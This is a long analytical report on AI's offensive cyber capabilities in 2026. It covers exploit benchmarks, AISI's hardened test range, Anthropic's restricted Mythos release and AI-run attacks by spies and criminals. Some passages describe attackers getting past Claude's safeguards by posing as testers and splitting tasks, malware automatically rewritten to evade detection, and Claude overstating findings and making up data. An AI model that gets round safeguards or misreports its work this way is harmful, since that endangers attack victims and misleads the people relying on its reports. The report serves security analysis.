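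To steal patient records, an attacker needs an exploit that replaces those 36 bytes with values that make the program do what the attacker wants, rather than just crash. Modern systems have protections against this. Many place code and data at random positions in memory each time a program starts, so the attacker does not know which values to write. If there were 2²⁸ possible positions, about 270 million, nearly every guess would crash the program again. The attacker often needs a second flaw that reveals the positions, and then has to make the two work together. When Brumley's group ran Mayhem on Debian programs, Mayhem produced fewer than two exploits for every 100 bugs it found.

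Skill at this step matters most in the days after a patch comes out, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Until a hospital installs the patch, its protection is the time an attacker needs to write the exploit.

Later models are considerably better. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Differences in software and budget may explain some of the gap between that score and the May scores, but probably not most of it.

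A smaller benchmark, ExploitBench, also gives partial credit for exploits that stop short of full control. On its 41 tasks, the leading American models averaged 76.2% in July and the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 was therefore much further behind at writing exploits than its complete run of The Last Ones suggests, probably because that range contains easier vulnerabilities.

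GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws from published explanations, or the newer flaws may be harder. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how it would do against a flaw disclosed last week. SecurityWeek reported that the model also found two zero-days on its own in a separate evaluation on recently disclosed flaws.

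These tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was broken into during a run of ExploitGym. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

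### Zero Energy

AISI built The Last Ones with a route through it. Completing it shows that a model can find and follow a route, but not that it could break into a network whose designers had tried to leave none. To test whether models could do that, AISI spent five months building another range with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-security agency, reviewed the design.

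The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems each have their own accounts and administrators, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and each machine runs software that blocks suspicious activity. AISI did not deliberately build in a route to the goal.

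A model started with a connection to the network but no password. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password stored by the research systems. This would let the model control those systems.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and infrastructure problems ended its twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months earlier, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold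 for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they give much less information about how the model would do on another one.

Besides running existing hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses about the services that blocked them, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A narrow tool such as a vulnerability scanner cannot work this way.

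A wrongly configured router gave the models an advantage that AISI had not intended. They could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they reached protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zero Energy is therefore a poor test of getting past a company's outer defences, though the router error doesn't make it unrealistic, since real networks have many wrong settings. AISI concluded in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models could find attack paths nobody had meant to leave.

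Other simplifications also helped the models. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on simulated machines. The systems lacked any patch issued since the start of September, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November. Many real organisations are at least that far behind. But Zero Energy had no careless employees to deceive and no ten-year-old scanners, which would have given an attacker more ways in. It also had no cloud services, which most companies now use, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on those.

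AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results on Zero Energy show what someone could do after removing or evading those safeguards. A member of the public who asked GPT-6 Astra to attack a company would usually get a refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

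### Attacks that nobody was watching

Neither range had a security team. In The Last Ones, a model could set off any number of alerts without consequence. Zero Energy's protective software could block an action, but no person or AI system investigated the blocked actions. AISI says its results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage in a live network.

This omission could matter a great deal, because the chance of being caught compounds over the steps of an attack, just as the chance of failure does. Suppose a model never fails at any of 32 steps, but each step carries a 5% chance that somebody notices and shuts it out. The chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19%. At 1% per step it would be 72%. The defender's chance at each step depends on whether anyone picks the real alarm out of thousands of false ones, and on how quickly they act. An attack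 as fast as the quickest run on Zero Energy would take about five and a half hours, so it could start and finish overnight.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company Irregular reports that the model scored 52% on evasion, the skill of staying hidden, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. From Sol to Astra, the average score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. Models seem to be improving more slowly at evasion than at breaking in, perhaps because developers have worked on it less. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This conflicts with its record on Zero Energy only if "hardened" means the same thing in both tests, and it may not, because AISI's network had no defenders and a misconfigured router.

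In May, AISI said it planned to add active defences to its ranges. It has also tried models on a real system, a staging copy of its research platform used to test changes before they go live. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for wrong settings in the platform, and found and fixed some. People directed the search and made the repairs, so the trial is better evidence that models can help defenders than that they can attack a monitored network on their own.

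AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could improve them. That is true of the model's skill at breaking in, but the same model might do worse against a company with a competent security team than it did on the range.

### The NCSC's conclusions

The NCSC responded on 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its results. In the NCSC blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation, with Zero Energy as his main evidence. A week earlier, the NCSC had reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

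The fullest summary of the post is KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. But it did not treat the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and it expected that defenders could detect such attacks. It told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

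These conclusions are reasonable on the evidence. If a model can break into a network that specialists spent five months securing, it can probably break into some that nobody has looked after. The claim that defenders could detect the attacks has less support, because nobody was trying to detect attacks on Zero Energy.

The NCSC also expects open-weight models to have comparable abilities during 2027, because AISI has found them four to six months behind the best closed models. Counting from November 2026, that would be March to May 2027. This estimate could be too early, because AISI measured the gap partly on ranges with planted vulnerabilities, where open-weight models do comparatively well. Kimi K3's scores on ExploitBench suggest that open-weight models are further behind at the kind of original research Zero Energy required.

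The centre advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they do not need to be there, and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It also advises them to replace or remove any internet-facing system they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that it may already have been compromised. A hospital could take unneeded systems off the internet fairly quickly. But it cannot patch a medical scanner within hours if the manufacturer has to approve every change, so it would have to keep the scanner off the internet.

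## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. That month it became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything as capable. By the end of August, the Chinese company Z.ai had released an open-weight model that Anthropic considered comparable, so by that assessment the defenders' lead lasted less than five months.

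### The April announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose security skills come from its general ability at coding and reasoning. The company wrote that only the most skilled people could still beat such models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, nearly all without human direction, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

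Anthropic gave three examples of flaws that developers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing it. The third was a set of flaws in Linux, which the model combined to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine, much as the hospital's attackers did on the clerk's computer.

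For many flaws that had no patch yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but it lets Anthropic prove later that it knew about the flaw in April.

Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon. It said it would offer models of this class to everyone only once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

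Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, which began with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

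### Finding and checking the flaws

The partners scanned their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic described the tools that it and its partners had built for this work. One maps a program's code, starts many copies of the model on different parts of it, sorts their findings and writes reports. Another identifies the parts an attacker would be most likely to target. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits its results both to better models and to better methods of steering them, running them at scale and filtering their output.

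The result is a list of candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. People at Anthropic or one of six outside security firms then reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write to the software's maintainers.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software on a dashboard. The latest total for candidates comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that has followed the project since April.

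| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

According to Anthropic, the outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates by 22 May and confirmed 1,726 (91%). So most of the candidates were probably real flaws, but they were often less serious than the model had rated them. The model rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical in severity. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 62.4%. If the same share holds for the rest, about 3,870 of the 6,202 are serious flaws.

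Maintainers often disagreed with Claude's assessments. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck (2026) compared ratings for the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. The maintainers of curl, the file-transfer program, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

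The partners' totals are much larger and harder to check. By 22 May, the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Most of these are presumably in the partners' private code, which outsiders cannot inspect.

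### Why patches lagged

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched so few of the open-source flaws. Its policy normally allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers patch without announcing it, so the count of patches was probably too low. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly because other people were sending them many poor AI-written bug reports. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

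By November, the 90-day period no longer explained much of the gap between reports and patches. Maintainers had received the first 1,596 reports at least 164 days earlier. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, 967 would still have had no known patch. Some of the 967 were surely false alarms, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports unchecked at the maintainers' request. But most were probably real, judging by the rate at which outside firms had confirmed the reports they checked.

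Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day and Anthropic reported about 21. At that patching rate, the 4,458 flaws without a known patch in November would take nearly four years to fix, even if nobody reported another one. Anthropic's stated average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw understates the delay, because it can include only flaws that already have a patch. In May, those were 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported.

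Companies fixed their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Businesses patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using a newly released Anthropic tool and Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

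A company can assign engineers to a repair and decide for itself when it is good enough, but a volunteer maintainer has to understand a stranger's report and write a patch that breaks nothing, often in spare time. Having the model write the patch only partly helps, because somebody still has to check that it is right. Some patches in the 2025 DARPA contest were faulty.

The number of patches is disputed. In November, VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. But VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is too harsh, because maintainers cannot fix candidates that nobody has reported to them. The fairest figure is probably 629 of 5,087, or about 12%.

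### Epoch AI's review

Opinions about the restriction differed from the start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

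Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, collected the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including ExploitGym, into one index for exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had judged the two models equal based on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

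The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 large software makers and projects published 142% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But spending on looking for flaws had also risen sharply, through Glasswing's credits and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

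Curl allows a rough comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier tools, because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview produced five reports about curl, and only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Mozilla's results suggest a larger improvement. It found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Neither case is conclusive, because curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find, and Mozilla had improved its methods as well as switching to a better model.

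Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better than earlier models. A model that can write an exploit can use it to prove that a suspected flaw is real. Garrity's figures suggest that Mythos Preview still rated severity much too high. Schneier was therefore partly right about finding flaws, but Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model, its skill at exploiting them, is well supported.

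### General release and rival programmes

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to the unofficial site mythos.one. Claude Mythos 5, a version for trusted partners, lifts those safeguards in some areas. Only 18 days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such models. With Fable 5, it began to restrict particular uses instead of the whole model.

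Other laboratories also gave defenders early or special access, as OpenAI did through Daybreak. In August Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners could use the model before the weights, the files needed to run it, were released, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

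Two weeks is long enough to test a model and warn a few companies, but far too short for most of the patching described above. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the exact figures matter little because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, as CAISI, the American testing centre, noted of an earlier Z.ai model.

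On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme with three tiers of access. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and qualifying teams get Anthropic's most capable models with fewer requests blocked. The early Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access tier.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This suggests Anthropic did not expect the filters it had relied on since June to be enough for its next models. Stopping simple techniques is a low standard for a filter on a much more capable model.

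### How long the head start lasted

The argument for giving defenders a head start is that they need the same skill as attackers, so a model that finds a flaw in Firefox helps whoever uses it first. If defenders use it first, they can patch the flaw, and an attacker who later gets an equally good model won't find it in patched copies. Other developers will catch up, so restriction can't keep the skill from attackers permanently, but it can give defenders time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as a "differential access" programme.

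The argument works only if defenders can find, patch and install before attackers catch up. There are several estimates of how long that took:

- Anthropic's own judgement gives the shortest lead. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights in late August, about 20 weeks after the April announcement.
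- Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber-security, as reported by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Applied to Mythos Preview, that lag would end between early October and early November.
- AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model whose weights came out in November with Anthropic's restricted model from June, a gap of about five months.

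Anthropic and Epoch AI probably disagree about GLM-5.3. Six to seven months before its release would be January or February, when the best closed models were weaker than Mythos Preview. Still, all the estimates of the head start are between four and seven months.

That was long enough for a well-staffed software maker. If a company found a serious flaw in mid-April, took two weeks to patch it, and its customers took another 39 days to install the patch (the average in Ko's figures from 2018), most customers would be safe by mid-June. But if the maintainers of an open-source project used the full 90 days to fix a flaw that Anthropic reported on 22 May, and installation took another 39 days, the process would end on 28 September, a month after GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic reported more than two-thirds of its open-source findings after 22 May.

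Patches also help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how quickly an attacker could use this information. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before it sends the update to users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 public fixes that had not yet reached users, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read a file from their computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

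The researchers had spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment, so a first-time attacker would pay more than $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. But the Firefox results show that a published fix can put users in danger until they install it. Both browsers now release weekly updates, but the model needed less than two days to develop an attack.

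VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two, which is somewhat reassuring. Patches may have come in time, attackers may have had easier ways in, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a run of critical disclosures in late October that people began to call "Black October". He thought the risks from AI models were starting to appear.

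The head start clearly helped Mozilla and other companies that could put engineers to work on their own code. For much open-source software, a longer restriction would have achieved little by itself, because three patches a day is only about a hundred a month. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits for using the model as it gave to open-source security groups. Giving maintainers more money would probably have achieved more in the same months. Anthropic's plan to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days from January 2027 will press maintainers to work faster without giving them more people. If they miss the deadline, attackers will have the details and an open-weight model that can use them.

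### Those left without access

All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic described the work as a priority for "democratic states" and argued that the US and its allies must keep their lead in AI. Even after the expansion to more than 15 countries, most of the world's governments and nearly all small organisations had no access.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers can run capable open-weight models in secret, while the restriction denied defenders the best model available. He expects criminals to sell access to such models much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. The restriction may therefore leave honest defenders worse off.

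The main reply is that people benefit from the search for flaws without having the model. The hospital uses Windows, a web browser and many open-source components, and the makers of those products can fix flaws for all their customers at once. Anthropic made this argument in May, and added that publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws. Epoch AI's review supports the second point, as it found no clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws on the same budget. Every new organisation with access also adds accounts that a criminal could steal, so giving the model to thousands of small defenders would probably have given it to some attackers too.

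This reply is strong for widely used software but weak for other software. A small country's tax office may depend on a local company's program that no Glasswing partner uses, and a patch to Linux will not fix that program. The office could scan it with a public model, but would get more false alarms than with Mythos Preview and probably has few people to check them. Epoch AI thought that raising fewer false alarms was one of Mythos Preview's main practical advantages in finding flaws. Organisations like the tax office would therefore benefit most from this advantage, but they were the least likely to have had the model.

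Fable 5 reduced the disadvantage after nine weeks, but its safeguards cannot always distinguish a defender from an attacker. In July, a provider's safeguards blocked some of the work of people responding to a real intrusion. Defenders can run open-weight models without a provider blocking their work. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders secure their systems. It may be the best model available to an organisation in a country that Anthropic does not serve.

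The October tiers address part of the complaint, because a security team no longer has to belong to a large company that Anthropic has chosen, though it still has to qualify. A small clinic with no security team is unlikely to apply, and it mainly needs someone to install existing patches. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind, but under the October scheme Anthropic still decides who gets its models and with which safeguards.

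## Spies and criminals: from supervised to unattended attacks

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an AI model did most of the work, but people approved the important steps. A year later, Google described a system that turned newly released patches into attacks without supervision. The evidence comes mainly from companies that sell AI models or security services, and it is less complete than the evidence from contests and tests. But these attacks took place on real networks rather than ones set up for a model to break into.

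### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

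GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside an attack framework, which is software that divides an attack into tasks, gives each task to a copy of a model, connects the model to other tools, and records the results for the next task. The group wrote little new malware and relied mostly on free security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Claude did most of the work of connecting these tools, a job that used to need a person.

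Claude's safeguards should have prevented this. To get round them, the operators claimed to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Their framework also gave Claude small tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then, according to Anthropic's summary of its report, made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. They decided whether to go from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords for lateral movement, and which data to take and keep.

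These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a vulnerability, write an exploit and use it, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database and sorting it by intelligence value, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the review. Even if all 30 targets had required six decisions of twenty minutes each, the decisions would have taken 60 hours, or about a week and a half of one person's work.

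The operators could not safely skip the reviews, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. Anthropic considered this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the evidence

Reports on an intrusion usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers that let other organisations check whether the same group attacked them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic published none. Anthropic did not name any of the security tools either, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published such details about another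 group that it believed was using language models. Anthropic also mistakenly wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in how governments see AI risk. But this case would be an odd one to use against open-source models, because the attackers used Anthropic's own closed model and got past its safeguards.

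The 80–90% figure is more doubtful. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cyber-security, calls the operation a hybrid of AI and human direction, and thinks existing frameworks and scripts could have been similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University, agrees that the attacks were trivial, but finds it worrying that the AI largely ran them itself.

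Anthropic attributes 10–20% of the effort to people overall, but did not explain what it counted as effort. In its two examples, the operator's share of the working time was only about 3–5%. Choosing targets and setting up each attack may account for the difference. People would have by far the larger share if Anthropic counted only the decisions that could start or stop an attack.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, a security specialist who refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. He partly confuses the share of the work Claude did with how often the attacks succeeded. Claude could do 90% of the work in 30 attacks and still fail in most of them, which is roughly what Anthropic described.

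AISI's later tests make a modest version of Anthropic's account plausible. The models of September 2025 were presumably weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, which got about halfway through The Last Ones. They could probably have done most of the routine work in an intrusion, with people checking their results and most of the attacks failing. Without indicators of compromise, outsiders still cannot check how many organisations the group broke into or how much Claude contributed.

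### Frameworks anyone can download

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that every class of attacker the company had investigated since December was using GTG-1002's way of working. Attackers no longer had to build their own framework, because anyone can download PentAGI, which has much of the same structure as GTG-1002's. Such frameworks are meant for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack it and report the weaknesses, but they work just as well without the organisation's permission.

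In May, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, described an early case. A group with suspected links to China had used two frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. Hexstrike kept a record of the target's exposed systems and switched between scanning tools according to what it found. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and tested whether they were real.

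Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes more cases from the autumn. One attacker used a framework called CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and another used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised organisations on dealing with "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks.

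In many of these cases, the framework automated separate steps of an intrusion and people managed the rest. SiliconANGLE reported on an attacker, probably after money, who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and built a very simple framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. It searched for passwords, fixed its own technical problems and changed its network addresses without an operator. Its traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

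Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, meaning how attackers combine models and tools, now distinguished dangerous attackers from the rest better than technical skill did. Downloadable frameworks supply much of that orchestration, so it may also become less useful for telling attackers apart.

### What spies and criminals gained

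The most sophisticated case in Anthropic's September report is a Russian-speaking espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The operators used AI to research targets, send deceptive e-mails, move through networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They stepped in mainly to improve the AI agents' instructions.

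The operators also automated their response to being detected. Agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if any did, changed it and retested it until none did. Attackers have always been able to evade signature matching by rewriting their malware, but this used to take skilled work, so each new signature slowed them down. Automation removes most of that delay. Defenders then have to rely more on what a program does when it runs, which is harder to disguise than its code.

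Criminals mainly gained speed and volume. Anthropic disrupted several operations that it suspects belonged to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider, and AI agents then did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login credentials for over 40 companies in about 34 hours. In a third case, the attackers used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

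In most of the operations in the report, the AI did more than answer questions, but people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Anthropic found no use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in any of the attacks. The company can see only activity on its own models, so the finding doesn't cover attackers who used competitors' or open-weight models.

An attack that began on 25 September 2026 needed even less supervision. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a hacker set AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites and did nothing further. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek and Claude models, or about $50 per break-in and $4 per website targeted.

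The agents failed on about 92% of the sites. That would be a poor result for a spy who needs a particular ministry's files, but it is a good one for a criminal who can make money from any victim. A hospital on the list would probably have escaped, though the hacker could spend another $4 to try again with a better model.

At this scale, leaving people out saves a lot of work. If each of 1,200 websites required five ten-minute decisions, one person would need 1,000 hours, or about six months, to make them all. GTG-1002 had only 30 attacks to review, so it had much less to gain from removing people.

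### exploit_agent

In the September edition of its tracker, Google reported no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets. On 16 November, it reported one, which it named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) covered the report the same day in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

The system continuously compared the code of widely used web software before and after each patch, inferred which vulnerability the patch had removed, then wrote an exploit and ran it. Suppose the maker of the hospital's appointment program fixes the flaw that let a long name overwrite memory. The new version adds a line that rejects any name over 64 bytes. Anyone who compares the two versions can infer that the old one accepts longer names, and that every hospital still running it is vulnerable.

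Google found exploit_agent on a staging server (a machine where attackers keep their tools and stolen data) that its operators had left exposed to the internet. The server also held victims' data and scripts for later stages of an attack. Some scripts guessed passwords, explored a victim's internal network or installed webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a website's server from outside. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells, presumably to give the operators sole control of the victim's server.

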